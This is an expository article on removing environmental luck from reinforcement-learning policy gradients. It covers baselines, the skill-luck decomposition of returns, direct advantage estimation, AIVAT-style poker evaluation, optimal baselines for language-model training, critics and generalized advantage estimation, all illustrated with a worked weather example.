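# Removing environmental luck from reinforcement-learning returns: baselines, hindsight credit assignment and return decomposition

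## Policy gradients and how chance enters them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error, shifting its behaviour towards actions that were followed by high numerical rewards. Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them and depend partly on chance, so a learning method needs a way to decide how much of an outcome to credit to each action. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem and usually cite Marvin Minsky's 1961 work for it.

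Policy gradient methods, a widely used family of algorithms, make an action more likely when a good outcome follows it, whether or not the action contributed to that outcome. In *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021) compare this to the fallacy of *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, which treats whatever happens after an action as its result. Several lines of research try to remove chance from this signal. Some subtract a well-chosen number, called a baseline, from the return, some estimate afterwards how much the action mattered, and some move rewards to the steps that produced them.

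### States, actions and returns

At each time step the agent is in a state s and picks an action a. The environment then produces a reward r and a new state, either of which may be partly random. The agent's policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. It depends on parameters θ, typically the weights of a neural network, which the agent changes as it learns. When the next state depends only on the current state and action, the setup is a Markov decision process.

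The return G is the sum of the rewards that follow a given step t:

G = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Setting it to 1 gives the plain sum.

A return is what happened once. Three averages describe what happens in general under the current policy:

- V(s), the value function, is the expected return from state s.
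- Q(s,a), the action-value function, is the expected return from state s after taking action a.
- A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), the advantage, is how much better action a is on average than the policy's usual choice in s.

These averages cover everything still undecided, including the agent's own later actions, which the same policy will pick. A learner would ideally use the advantage. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, point out that a step along the policy gradient should raise the probability of better-than-average actions and lower that of worse-than-average ones, and the sign of the advantage separates the two. But the agent isn't given the advantages and has to estimate them from returns.

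The last ingredient is the score, ∇log π(a|s), the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken. Moving θ in this direction makes that action more likely.

### REINFORCE

The oldest algorithm of the family comes from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. After each trial it changes the parameters by

Δθ = α · (G − b) · ∇log π(a|s)

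where α is a small learning rate and b is a baseline, a number that must not depend on the action just taken. In the simplest version b is zero and the update is just the score times the return. A large return gives the action a large push and a small return gives it a small one. Williams called the family REINFORCE, an acronym that spells out the three factors in the formula.

A short calculation justifies the rule. In a single state, the expected return is the sum over actions of π(a)·Q(a), and its gradient is the sum of ∇π(a)·Q(a). Because ∇π(a) equals π(a)·∇log π(a), the gradient is also the average of Q(a)·∇log π(a) over the actions the policy takes. The agent does not know Q(a), but the returns G it observes after taking action a average to Q(a), so G can stand in for it. Averaged over many trials, G times the score, ∇log π(a), therefore equals the true gradient of the expected return.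 Williams proved this and showed that it still holds with a baseline.

For tasks with many steps, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved a general version, the policy gradient theorem:

∇J = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(a|s) · Q(s,a)

Here J is the policy's expected performance and d(s) is how often the policy visits state s. Changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits, but the theorem has no term for that effect, so an agent can estimate the gradient by running its policy and recording what happens. In the usual multi-step form, each action's score multiplies only the rewards from that step onwards, since an action cannot affect earlier rewards.

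### The weather example

A small example shows how luck affects this rule. An agent makes a single decision, and it currently chooses action A or action B with probability 1/2 each. Action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0. A fair coin flip, representing the weather, then adds 10 for sun or 0 for rain. The agent observes only the total. Whatever the weather, the total is 1 higher with A than with B.

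The four equally likely returns are 11 and 1 for A, and 10 and 0 for B. With no baseline, the update weights B on a sunny day ten times as heavily as A on a rainy day. Subtracting the average return, 5.5, gives a more sensible signal that is positive for above-average returns and negative for below-average ones.

The policy has one parameter, the preference for A, which the logistic function converts into the probability p of choosing A. Williams showed that the score for this kind of two-action unit is 1 − p after A and −p after B. Here p = 0.5, so the scores are +0.5 and −0.5.

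| Action | Weather | Return | Signal (return − 5.5) | Change in preference for A (signal × score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | sun | 11 | +5.5 | +2.75 |
| A | rain | 1 | −4.5 | −2.25 |
| B | sun | 10 | +4.5 | −2.25 |
| B | rain | 0 | −5.5 | +2.75 |

Half of the outcomes push the policy the wrong way, making B more likely after a lucky coin flip or A less likely after an unlucky one. The expected return is 6 after A and 5 after B, so the true advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. Each signal in the table is one of these small advantages plus or minus 5 from the coin.

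Yet the rule is right on average. The last column has a mean of +0.25, which equals the slope of the expected return with respect to the preference. The expected return is 5 + p, so that slope is p(1 − p), or 0.25 at p = 1/2. The raw returns give the same mean, because the score averages to zero and so does its product with any baseline fixed before the action.

### Bias and variance

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many samples equals the true policy gradient. Its variance measures how widely the samples scatter around their average. In the weather example, REINFORCE is unbiased but has high variance. The standard deviation of its updates is 2.5, ten times their mean of 0.25.

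Averaging over more trials makes the update more reliable, but slowly. The update points the wrong way half the time after one trial, in 38% of cases when averaged over 10 trials, in about 14% over 100, and in about 2% over 400. That is a lot of trials for a choice between two actions when one is always better. A learner also does not normally wait for 400 trials before changing its policy. If B is tried on a few sunny days early on, the learner chooses B more often, which leaves fewer trials of A to correct the mistake.

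Unlike variance, bias does not average out with more data. Suppose we try to cancel the luck by subtracting the expected return of whichever action the agent took, which is 6 for A and 5 for B. The signals become +5 and −5 for both actions, so the luck remains but the difference between the actions is lost, and the average update is zero. Schulman and colleagues call bias more pernicious than variance because high variance means that an algorithm needs more samples, while bias can leave it at a poor solution even with unlimited samples. Their own method nonetheless accepts some bias in exchange for a large cut in variance.

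How much variance slows REINFORCE depends on the task. Sutton and colleagues wrote in their introduction that it learns much more slowly than methods that use value functions, but they did not run an experiment to show this. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, a small enough learning rate assures an improvement in expected performance, but high variance may make learning slow.

### Three sources of randomness

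The weather coin is a random event in the environment that the agent cannot influence. Environmental luck is the part of a return that comes from such events, and it can be spread over many rewards. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that chooses between two actions and then receives a long series of noisy rewards before the consequence of its choice appears. The noise does not depend on the choice, but a method that uses complete sampled returns includes all of it in the chosen action's credit.

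Returns also vary because of other agents. Mesnard and colleagues give the example of Alice, a girl who joins a soccer game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is a strong player and scores the winning goal. If a win counts as +1, REINFORCE makes everything Alice did during the game more likely, including her mistakes. Subtracting her expected result does not help much, because before the game she had no reason to think Megan was better than average.

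One could file teammates under "environment" and stop there, and some algorithms do exactly that. The reason to keep them separate is that teammates are themselves learning and exploring, which adds noise of its own. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, analysed an estimator that scores each agent with the value of the whole team's joint action. They compared it with one that scores each agent on its own action alone, and proved that the order of the excess variance depends linearly on the number of agents. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) follows their analysis and gives a rough formula for the variance of one agent's gradient in a team of N:

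variance ≈ (noise from the agent's own exploration) + (N − 1) × (noise from each other agent)

In a large team, the second term is much larger than the first, and the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows linearly with N. The paper confirms this growth in a controlled congestion game.

Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, give a harsher case. N agents each choose between two actions with probability 1/2, and the team earns a reward of 1 only if all of them choose the same action. The paper states that the chance of a single-sample gradient pointing in a correct direction shrinks as 0.5 to the power N. In the printed proposition, the team is rewarded for either unanimous choice, so the true gradient is zero by symmetry and no direction is correct. The result does hold if only one of the two unanimous choices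 earns the reward. With ten agents, about one sample in a thousand then carries any signal, and the rest have a return of zero and contribute nothing to the gradient. This failure is milder than Alice's, where the signal is strong and wrong.

The remaining source of chance is the agent's own later choices. A policy that explores is random by design, so a good move early in a game may be followed by a careless one, and the final result counts against both. Schulman and colleagues observe that the variance of the gradient grows with the length of the task because the effect of one action mixes with the effects of past and future ones. This noise affects the evaluation of an action just as the weather does. If the weather coin were replaced with a second decision that the agent makes at random, worth 10 or 0, the four returns of the first decision would not change. Unlike the noise from the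 weather, though, this noise disappears once the agent learns to make the second decision well.

The randomness of the current action belongs in none of these groups. The agent needs it to learn, because an agent that never tried B could not compare B with A.

*The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju et al., 2018) splits the variance of the policy gradient into parts due to the states the agent visited, the action it sampled in each state, and everything that followed. It reports measurements of these parts during training on Humanoid, a benchmark in which a simulated body learns to walk. With discounted returns and a state-dependent baseline, what followed the action contributed far more variance than the choice of action, and the states visited contributed little. The split does not separate the environment's randomness from the agent's own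 later actions. In a physics simulation that adds little noise of its own, the later actions probably contribute more, so a method that removed only environmental luck might gain little there.

### Two tests for any method

This suggests two questions about any method for removing chance from the learning signal. Is the estimator unbiased, and under what conditions? Does it remove randomness from the environment, from other agents, or from the agent's own later choices? REINFORCE with the average return subtracted is unbiased as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action taken. In the weather example, it removes none of the randomness, because every signal still includes the coin's plus or minus 5.

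## Splitting a return exactly into skill and luck

In the weather example, anyone who knows the rules can separate the coin's effect from the action's. A return of 11 after action A on a sunny day consists of 5.5 for an average day, 0.5 for choosing the better action and 5 for the sun. Pan and Schölkopf (2024) showed in *Skill or Luck?* that every return in a Markov decision process splits exactly in this way.

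Their formula uses one new quantity, the luck term:

B(s, a, s′) = V(s′) − E[V(s′) | s, a]

Here s′ is the state that followed the action, and E[V(s′) | s, a] is the average value of the states that could have followed it, weighted by their probabilities. B is positive when chance led to a state with a higher value than this average, and negative when it led to one with a lower value.

### The derivation

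The argument is easiest in an environment without chance. There an action always leads to the same next state, so Q(s,a) is r + γV(s′) and the advantage is

A(s,a) = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Now add up the advantages along an episode, multiplying the one at step t by γ^t. Step 0 contributes +γV(s₁) and step 1 contributes −γV(s₁), so the two cancel, and the same happens at every later step. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Only the rewards, which add up to G, and the starting value survive:

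Σ γ^t A(t) = G − V(s₀)

Chance breaks the cancellation. The advantage now contains the average value of the possible next states, while the next step starts from the one state that occurred. The gap between them is γB, so at each step

r + γV(s′) − V(s) = A(s,a) + γB(s,a,s′)

The left side is the temporal-difference error, a quantity that many critics use. It still telescopes, and summing both sides gives the identity:

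G = V(s₀) + Σ γ^t [A(t) + γB(t)]

This holds for each episode as well as on average. It also holds whichever policy produced the episode, as long as V, A and B are all defined for the same policy π.

### Nature as a second player

Pan and Schölkopf also derive B in another way. They divide each time step into two moves. The agent picks an action a in state s, then an imaginary player called nature picks the next state s′. Nature has no goal, and its policy is fixed to the environment's transition probabilities. Game theorists have long treated dice and shuffled cards the same way.

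Before nature's move, the value of the future is E[V(s′) | s, a], and afterward it is V(s′). The difference is nature's advantage, which equals B.

The skill terms A and the luck terms B both average to zero because each is a quantity minus its own average. The average of Q(s,a) over π's actions is V(s), and the average of V(s′) over the possible next states is E[V(s′) | s, a]. If a different policy produced the episodes, the luck terms still average to zero, but the average total of the skill terms is the amount by which that policy does better or worse than π.

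In the weather example, sun and rain are two states that follow the decision, with values of 10 and 0. Their average is 5, so B is +5 for sun and −5 for rain.

| Action | Weather | Return | V | A (skill) | B (luck) | A × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | sun | 11 | 5.5 | +0.5 | +5 | +0.25 |
| A | rain | 1 | 5.5 | +0.5 | −5 | +0.25 |
| B | sun | 10 | 5.5 | −0.5 | +5 | +0.25 |
| B | rain | 0 | 5.5 | −0.5 | −5 | +0.25 |

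A learner that used only the skill term would make the same update in all four cases, +0.25, which is the true gradient. But it would still have to estimate the skill term from noisy returns.

### Learning the parts by regression

In *Direct Advantage Estimation*, Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021) had already shown how to estimate advantages without first learning V or Q. They fit an estimate Â that must average to zero over the policy's actions in every state. Under that constraint, they choose Â to minimize the variance that remains after subtracting its values along an episode from the return. They proved that the function that minimizes this variance is the true advantage.

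Their motive was that Q is an unstable target. Suppose that in each state of a chain, "up" gives a reward of 1, "down" gives 0, and both lead to the same next state. The Q of "up" includes all later rewards, so it shifts whenever the agent's later behaviour changes, but the advantage of "up" depends only on how likely the agent is to choose it in the current state. In a version with 128 states, Direct Advantage Estimation came close to the true advantages, while noise in the returns made the estimates from Schulman and colleagues' method less accurate. Schulman and colleagues' method still gave better policies early in training, when the fitted Â was heavily biased. On 49 Atari games with a standard network, Direct Advantage Estimation had the higher average score over training in 32 and Schulman and colleagues' method in 10, with no clear difference in the other seven.

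This version requires on-policy data, meaning episodes from the agent's current policy. Reusing old episodes would reduce the number of new ones needed, but old episodes come from earlier versions of the policy. The method can use them unchanged in a deterministic environment, but it gives wrong answers when the environment involves chance.

In Pan and Schölkopf's counterexample, a single coin flip either ends the episode with no reward or lets the agent choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0. Suppose the policy we want to evaluate takes the 1 with probability 0.9, so that the start is worth 0.45, but the stored episodes come from a policy that chose evenly. Their formula for the fit without luck terms gives a starting value of about 0.34, however many episodes the agent has. If we add luck terms of +0.45 and −0.45 for the coin, the true values fit every episode with zero error. The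 fit then no longer depends on how often each kind of episode occurs in the data, and therefore not on which policy collected them.

Off-policy Direct Advantage Estimation therefore fits all three parts together. Over stretches of n steps, it minimises the average of

[ Σ γ^t (r(t) − Â(t) − γB̂(t)) + γ^n V̂(sₙ) − V̂(s₀) ]²

where the sum runs from t = 0 to n − 1 and V̂(sₙ) stands in for the rewards after the stretch ends. Â must average to zero over the actions of π, and B̂ must average to zero over the possible next states. The true A, B and V solve this problem, and they are the only solution if the stored data can include every possible transition.

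Without the two constraints the fit would be useless, because setting V̂ and Â to zero and attributing every reward to luck would give zero error. The constraint on Â is easy to impose, because the agent knows its own action probabilities and can subtract its average over actions. The constraint on B̂ requires the probability of each possible next state. Usually the agent doesn't know these probabilities and there are far too many states to sum over, so it needs a model of the environment's transitions.

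Pan and Schölkopf used a conditional variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress data and reconstruct it. The encoder looks at a state, an action and the state that followed, and assigns the transition to one of a few codes (16 in their experiments). The decoder tries to reconstruct the next state from the old state, the action and the code. A further component, the prior, predicts how likely each code is before the next state is known. Another network gives each code a score g, and the luck estimate is the score of the code that occurred minus the average score under the prior:

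B̂(s, a, s′) = E[g | s, a, s′] − E[g | s, a]

This averages close to zero over next states if the model is accurate. In the weather example, two codes would be enough. If sun scores 10 and rain scores 0, each with a prior of one half, B̂ is +5 for sun and −5 for rain.

### Does the luck term help?

Pan and Schölkopf tested the method on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. Transitions are deterministic in Breakout and Space Invaders and random in Asterix, Freeway and Seaquest. They changed only the formula for training the critic. One variant ignored both A and B, one included A, and one included both. They also ran Tree Backup, an established method for off-policy data. Each agent trained for 10 million frames, with 20 random seeds per setting and stretches of 8, 16 or 32 steps. These are the mean scores at 32 steps, with standard errors:

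| Game | Transitions | Neither term | A only | A and B | Tree Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | deterministic | 3,179 ± 662 | 8,120 ± 618 | 7,372 ± 582 | 10,140 ± 338 |
| Space Invaders | deterministic | 308 ± 32 | 12,560 ± 441 | 14,970 ± 349 | 17,374 ± 585 |
| Asterix | random | 2.0 ± 0.1 | 215 ± 8 | 269 ± 14 | 39 ± 1 |
| Freeway | random | 8.2 ± 0.8 | 58.8 ± 0.1 | 62.9 ± 0.3 | 5.1 ± 0.8 |
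| Seaquest | random | 4.0 ± 0.1 | 822 ± 53 | 1,225 ± 64 | 266 ± 19 |

Most of the improvement comes from A. In the games with random transitions, adding B to A raised the score by 25% in Asterix, 7% in Freeway and 49% in Seaquest. At 8 steps, adding B doubled the Seaquest score but made no clear difference in Asterix. It also made no clear difference in Breakout, as the theory predicts, because Breakout is deterministic and its luck term is always zero.

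Space Invaders fits this pattern less well. B raised the score there by about 20% at every length, though the game has no random transitions. Pan and Schölkopf suggest that the agent cannot see the game's whole state, so some of what happens next looks random to it. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it or rule it out. No game appears in both a deterministic and a random version, so the comparison mixes the effect of chance with other differences between the games. The correction also slowed training, which took about 15 hours with the transition model and about 2 without it.

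Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later dealt with both the hidden information and the cost. They replaced the state with the history h of everything the agent has observed, done and received, and redefined the luck term as

B = r + γV(h′) − Q(h, a)

This version includes the discount factor and also counts luck in the reward itself. In the weather example, it gives 11 − 6 = 5 for action A on a sunny day. A model that needs less compute predicts several candidate summaries of the next screen instead of reconstructing the screen.

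On 47 full Atari games, a larger and broader test than MinAtar, the complete method had an aggregate score of 2.79, with five seeds and 20 million frames each. Setting B to zero during training reduced the score to 1.75, so the luck term clearly mattered. The Atari games are deterministic by design. Some randomness came from a test setting that occasionally repeats the agent's previous action, but Pan and Schölkopf attribute most of the uncertainty to what the agent could not see. Much of this "luck" therefore came from the agent's limited view of the game, and an agent with a better view would have had less of it.

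### Subtracting luck when the odds are known

Card games don't require a learned transition model, because the rules fix the probability of every deal. Poker results are extremely noisy, so researchers who evaluate poker programs have used these known probabilities since 2006. In 2015 the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a forced bet used as a unit of stakes). Professionals consider that margin huge, but it was only on the edge of statistical significance.

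The MIVAT method uses a rough guess, u, at the value of each situation. For every chance event, it adds to the result the average value of u across all the cards that could have come, minus the value of u after the card that did. This correction is the luck term with its sign reversed and u in place of V. It averages to zero whatever u is, so a bad guess cannot bias the result.

In the weather example, suppose an evaluator values sun at 8 when it is really worth 10. The correction is −4 for sun and +4 for rain, which turns the returns for action A from 11 and 1 into 7 and 5. Their average is still 6, and the luck has shrunk from ±5 to ±1. Wrong probabilities do more harm. If the evaluator used the right values but put the chance of sun at 60% instead of 50%, every corrected return would be 1 too high. A learned transition model can introduce this kind of error, which would distort the comparison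 between actions if it affected one more than another.

*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) corrects for a program's own random choices as well as for the deal. It can do this when the evaluator knows the program's strategy, because those choices are then chance events with known odds. It also averages over the private cards the program might have held, since the opponent can't see them and would have acted the same way whichever ones the program held. Burch and colleagues proved that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed u.

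Over one million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em that a program played against itself, the standard deviation of the result per hand was 26.0 chips. MIVAT reduced it to 21.3, MIVAT combined with the averaging over private cards to 16.1, and AIVAT to 8.1. The number of hands an evaluator needs grows with the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT needs about a tenth as many hands as the raw results would. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), AIVAT reduced the number of hands needed by an even larger factor in the evaluation of DeepStack, a stronger poker program.

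The reduction in standard deviation depends on how well u matches the actual play. In Leduc hold'em, a toy version of poker, Burch and colleagues could compute nearly exact values for self-play, and AIVAT removed over 99% of the standard deviation. When the opponent called or raised at random instead, those values no longer matched the play, and AIVAT removed between 48% and 75%.

The correction can reverse the apparent result of a match. Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, lost 0.070 big blinds per hand over 10,000 hands against professionals, with a standard error of 0.088. The AIVAT estimate for the same hands was a gain of 0.048, with a standard error of 0.025. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, accept that result but use the same hands to show how the method can go wrong. By choosing u after seeing the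 data, they could produce estimates showing with overwhelming statistical confidence that each player had won, and others showing that each had lost. The estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the evaluator fixes u beforehand.

Kim and Sandholm also gave less weight to hands for which u was uncertain. They report that this reduces the number of hands required by 43% compared with their unweighted estimate, which was noisier than the raw results. Their standard errors imply a reduction of about 27% compared with the raw results.

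A learner could not use AIVAT unchanged. AIVAT evaluates a whole strategy, so it can average out every choice the program makes. A learner has to keep the effect of the action it is judging, so it can remove only luck and the effects of later actions.

### How much of a game is chance?

The identity divides up a single return, whereas a variance decomposition divides up the variance of results over many games. *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games* (Cloud and Laber, 2020) holds all the chance events fixed, such as the order of the deck, and averages the result over everything the players might do. The chance component is the variance of this average from one deck order to another. In the weather example, the total variance is 25.25, of which the coin accounts for 25 and the choice of action for 0.25.

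They also describe a division into skill, chance and a remainder, where skill is the variance that the players' ratings explain. Their test case is a form of rock-paper-scissors in which each player also picks a number, which stands for skill. The higher number wins unless a bonus for winning at rock-paper-scissors outweighs it, and a coin flip sometimes decides the game instead. With two numbers, no bonus and a coin that decides half of the games, their formulas give 0.125 for skill and 0.625 for chance, with no remainder. When the bonus affects results, the rock-paper-scissors moves produce a remainder because they count as neither skill nor chance.

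Cloud and Laber then analysed about 150,000 hands that DeepStack had played, most of them against an evaluation program and the rest against 33 human players. For most opponents, chance explained between 0% and 2% of the variance in profit per hand. Cloud and Laber warn against reading this surprisingly low figure as a measure of luck, because their chance component includes only the average effect of the cards. It leaves out how cards and bets interact. For example, a strong hand may win a lot or almost nothing depending on the betting. They also describe a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a player and a machine both choose at random. The chance component is zero because no move by the machine favours either side on average, yet the result seems to the player to be pure luck.

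The MIVAT figures show how much the definition matters. Correcting for the cards cut the standard deviation from 26.0 to 21.3, which removed about a third of the variance. MIVAT values each card based on the betting so far, so it captures part of the combined effect. The players were different, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is very wide. There is still no settled measure, and *Seeding for Success* (Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas, 2025) introduced another one and used it to compare 15 tabletop games.

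### What the split depends on

V, A and B all depend on the policy, so the same events can split into skill and luck differently for different agents. If the agent in the weather example chose action A 90% of the time, V would be 5.9 and the skill term for A would be 0.1 instead of 0.5. If it always chose A, the skill term would be zero. The skill term measures how much better an action is than the agent's own average behavior, so it is zero even for a perfect player.

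Luck also depends on the policy. Suppose that sun now gives the agent a choice between rewards of 10 and 0, instead of a reward of 10 directly. If the agent chooses at random, the sunny state has a value of 5, so the luck terms are plus and minus 2.5. If it always takes the 10, the luck terms from the same coin are plus and minus 5. An agent's old estimates of luck therefore become outdated as its policy improves.

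The split also needs accurate values, but its parts add up to the return whether or not the values are accurate. In the original example, the agent might correctly value the start at 5.5 but value the sunny state at 8 instead of 10. A sunny day after action A then splits into 5.5 for the start, −0.5 for the skill of choosing A, +4 for luck and +2 for the skill of a later step at which the agent had no choice. The total is still 11, but A, the better action, now looks like a mistake. The error is visible only because the skill terms for A and B should average to zero and are now −0.5 and −1.5.

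## State-value baselines and critics

Few learners estimate skill and luck separately. Most learn only V, which they subtract from the return as a baseline. Some also use V in place of the later part of the return, in which case it is called a critic.

### Why a state baseline adds no bias

Let b(s) be any function of the state. Its value is settled before the agent picks an action, so its average contribution to the update in state s is

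Σ_a π(a|s) · ∇log π(a|s) · b(s) = b(s) · Σ_a ∇π(a|s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the identity π·∇log π = ∇π. The last step holds because the action probabilities sum to 1 for any parameters, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

This argument does not require b to be a good estimate of V. A badly wrong baseline makes the update noisier but does not change its average. Schulman and colleagues proved a slightly more general version, in which the baseline may also depend on all earlier states and actions.

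### The baseline with the lowest variance

Since every b(s) gives the same average update, a learner can choose the one with the least variance. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which one that is. Because the average update is fixed, minimizing the variance means minimizing the mean square of the update, which is the average of ‖score‖²·(G − b)². Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

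b*(s) = E[‖∇log π(a|s)‖² · Q(s,a)] / E[‖∇log π(a|s)‖²]

where both averages run over the policy's actions in s. This is an average of returns in which each action counts in proportion to its squared score. Any other baseline adds a variance of E[‖score‖²]·(b − b*)².

V is a different average, because it weights actions by their probability alone. The two can be some way apart. With two actions, Greensmith and colleagues' formula reduces to

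b* = π(B)·Q(A) + π(A)·Q(B)

so each action's value gets the other action's probability as its weight. In the weather example with even odds, b* and V are both 5.5. If the agent chooses A 90% of the time, V is 5.9 but b* is 5.1. The rare action B has a score of −0.9 against 0.1 for A, so its updates are much larger, and the best baseline sits close to the returns that B produces.

The variance of a single update in the weather example is as follows:

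| Baseline | A chosen 50% of the time | A chosen 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.81 | 4.59 |
| V | 6.25 | 2.31 |
| b* | 6.25 | 2.25 |

Subtracting V roughly halves the variance. Moving from V to b* gains nothing in the first case and about 2.5% in the second.

This is one reason most researchers use V. Another is that V is easier to learn, because a network can fit it by ordinary regression from states to returns, whereas learning b* also requires the size of the score for every action taken. Greensmith and colleagues did give an algorithm that learns b* from experience, and reported that it improved performance in preliminary experiments. Unlike b*, V can also serve as a critic.

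*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the true value function as the baseline that minimizes variance. This common simplification is correct when the squared score is uncorrelated with the value of the action. Similarly, Greensmith and colleagues note that the average value is a good constant baseline if the squared score and the value are nearly independent.

### Optimal baselines for language models

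The squared-score weights were rarely used in practice for years, but several papers from 2025 and 2026 use them to train language models. In this setting, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the reward usually comes after the response is complete. Value networks are hard to train here, so many methods use the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt as the baseline.

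*On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) calls the exact b* impractical because it requires a separate gradient norm for every response. The paper assumes that the gradients of different tokens are nearly orthogonal and have similarly distributed norms. A response's squared gradient norm then grows with its length, so length can replace it as the weight. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) keeps the squared gradient norms as weights and leaves each response out of its own baseline. When all the norms are equal, the baseline is the average reward of the other responses.

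Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, go further and compute a separate baseline for each token position. They weight each response by its squared scores summed up to that position. The reasoning is that noise accumulates along a response, and that two responses can swap ranks: one that is quiet at token 100 may be among the noisiest by token 600. To avoid computing a gradient for every token, they replace the squared score with

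1 − 2π(y) + Σ_v π(v)²

where π(y) is the probability of the token chosen and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The model has already computed these probabilities. The quantity is close to 0 when the model was nearly certain of the token it chose, so confident tokens have little influence on the baseline.

Li and colleagues report that groups of 4 responses match the performance usually obtained with 32, which cuts the tokens used in training by over 65%, and that training stays stable where the comparison methods collapse after a surge in gradient size. This benefit is much larger than the weather example would suggest. Language-model responses differ widely in their squared scores, which is when b* and V are likely to differ most. However, the baseline is optimal only under certain structural conditions, and in practice each response is included in its own baseline. Li and colleagues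 call the resulting bias negligible because it shrinks as 1/N for a group of N, but in a group of four, each response has on average a quarter of the weight in its own baseline.

### What a state baseline leaves behind

None of these refinements removes the luck from a return. In the table above, the figures for b* are 6.25 and 2.25, both due entirely to the coin. A lemma from Greensmith and colleagues generalizes this by splitting the variance of the gradient estimate into two parts. The baseline affects only the first part, which is the variance that would remain if every sampled return were replaced by its expected value. The second part comes from the scatter of returns around their expected values and is the same for every baseline.

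Subtracting V(s) corrects for how good the situation was when the agent made its choice, so an agent gets no credit for starting in a lucky state. But all the randomness after that choice stays in the signal, whether it comes from the environment, other agents or the agent's own later choices.

### Replacing the later return with a critic

A critic removes some of that later randomness by cutting the return short. Instead of waiting for all the rewards, the agent takes the first one and adds the estimated value of the state it has reached:

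δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This is the temporal-difference error from the previous section, which equals A + γB when the values are exact. It therefore contains the luck of only one transition. The value of s′ averages over everything random after s′, including the agent's own later choices.

How much this helps depends on when the luck occurs. In the weather example, the coin falls in the same step as the action. On a sunny day after action A, the error is 1 + 10 − 5.5 = 5.5, the same as the return minus V, so the critic makes no difference. Now suppose the reward for the action comes immediately but the coin falls one step later. The state in between has value 5, so the error is 1 + 5 − 5.5 = +0.5 after A and 0 + 5 − 5.5 = −0.5 after B. These are the true advantages, unaffected by the weather. If ten coins fell on ten later days, the return would include the luck of all ten, but the one-step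 error would still include none of it.

The one-step error can be biased when the critic is wrong, because V(s′), unlike a baseline, depends on the action that led to s′. Suppose the reward for A also arrives a step late, together with the weather. The intermediate state is then worth 6 after A and 5 after B. A critic that hasn't yet learned to distinguish them might value both at 5.5, and the one-step error would then be 5.5 − 5.5 = 0 after either action. While the critic values them equally, the average update is zero and the policy stops improving, however much data the agent collects. The full return minus V is far noisier but still correct on average.

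Greensmith and colleagues showed that the true value function isn't always the ideal critic. In their simplest example, every state has the same value c, so no action matters and the true gradient is zero. Multiplying the score by a critic of c gives updates that scatter around zero, while a critic wrongly set to 0 everywhere gives exactly zero each time. This example is a little artificial, since the update has no baseline and shifting the critic by c has the same effect as subtracting a baseline. They also constructed a less trivial case.

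### Generalized advantage estimation

The full return and the one-step error are two ends of a range. In between, an agent can add up k real rewards before it turns to the critic:

Â^(k) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + … + γ^(k−1)·r(t+k−1) + γ^k·V(s(t+k)) − V(s(t))

A larger k means more sampled luck and less reliance on the critic. Generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman and colleagues proposed, takes a weighted average over all k, with weights that shrink by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, for each extra step. After the terms are collected, the average has a simple form:

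Â(t) = Σ (γλ)^l · δ(t+l), summed over l = 0, 1, 2, …

With λ = 0 this is the one-step error, and with λ = 1 it is the full return minus V. If the values are exact, each δ can be replaced by A + γB:

Â(t) = A(t) + γB(t) + Σ (γλ)^l · [A(t+l) + γB(t+l)], summed over l = 1, 2, …

The later terms average to zero, so with exact values the estimator is unbiased for any λ. They add only noise to the evaluation of the action at step t, and λ reduces them. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, luck in the transition immediately after the action enters in full, while luck that arrives 50 steps later enters at about 8% of its size.

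The same weights also reduce the credit for real consequences that the critic fails to predict. If an action leads to a reward 50 steps later and the critic does not predict it until it arrives, the action gets only about 8% of the credit it should. The choice of λ therefore depends on an assumption about how far ahead the critic can predict rewards.

The discount factor γ is a second control, which Schulman and colleagues use only to reduce variance. Their objective is the undiscounted sum of rewards, so a γ below 1 underweights distant rewards and biases the gradient even with a perfect critic. A λ below 1 causes bias only when the critic is wrong. This probably explains why the best values of λ in their experiments were much lower than the best values of γ.

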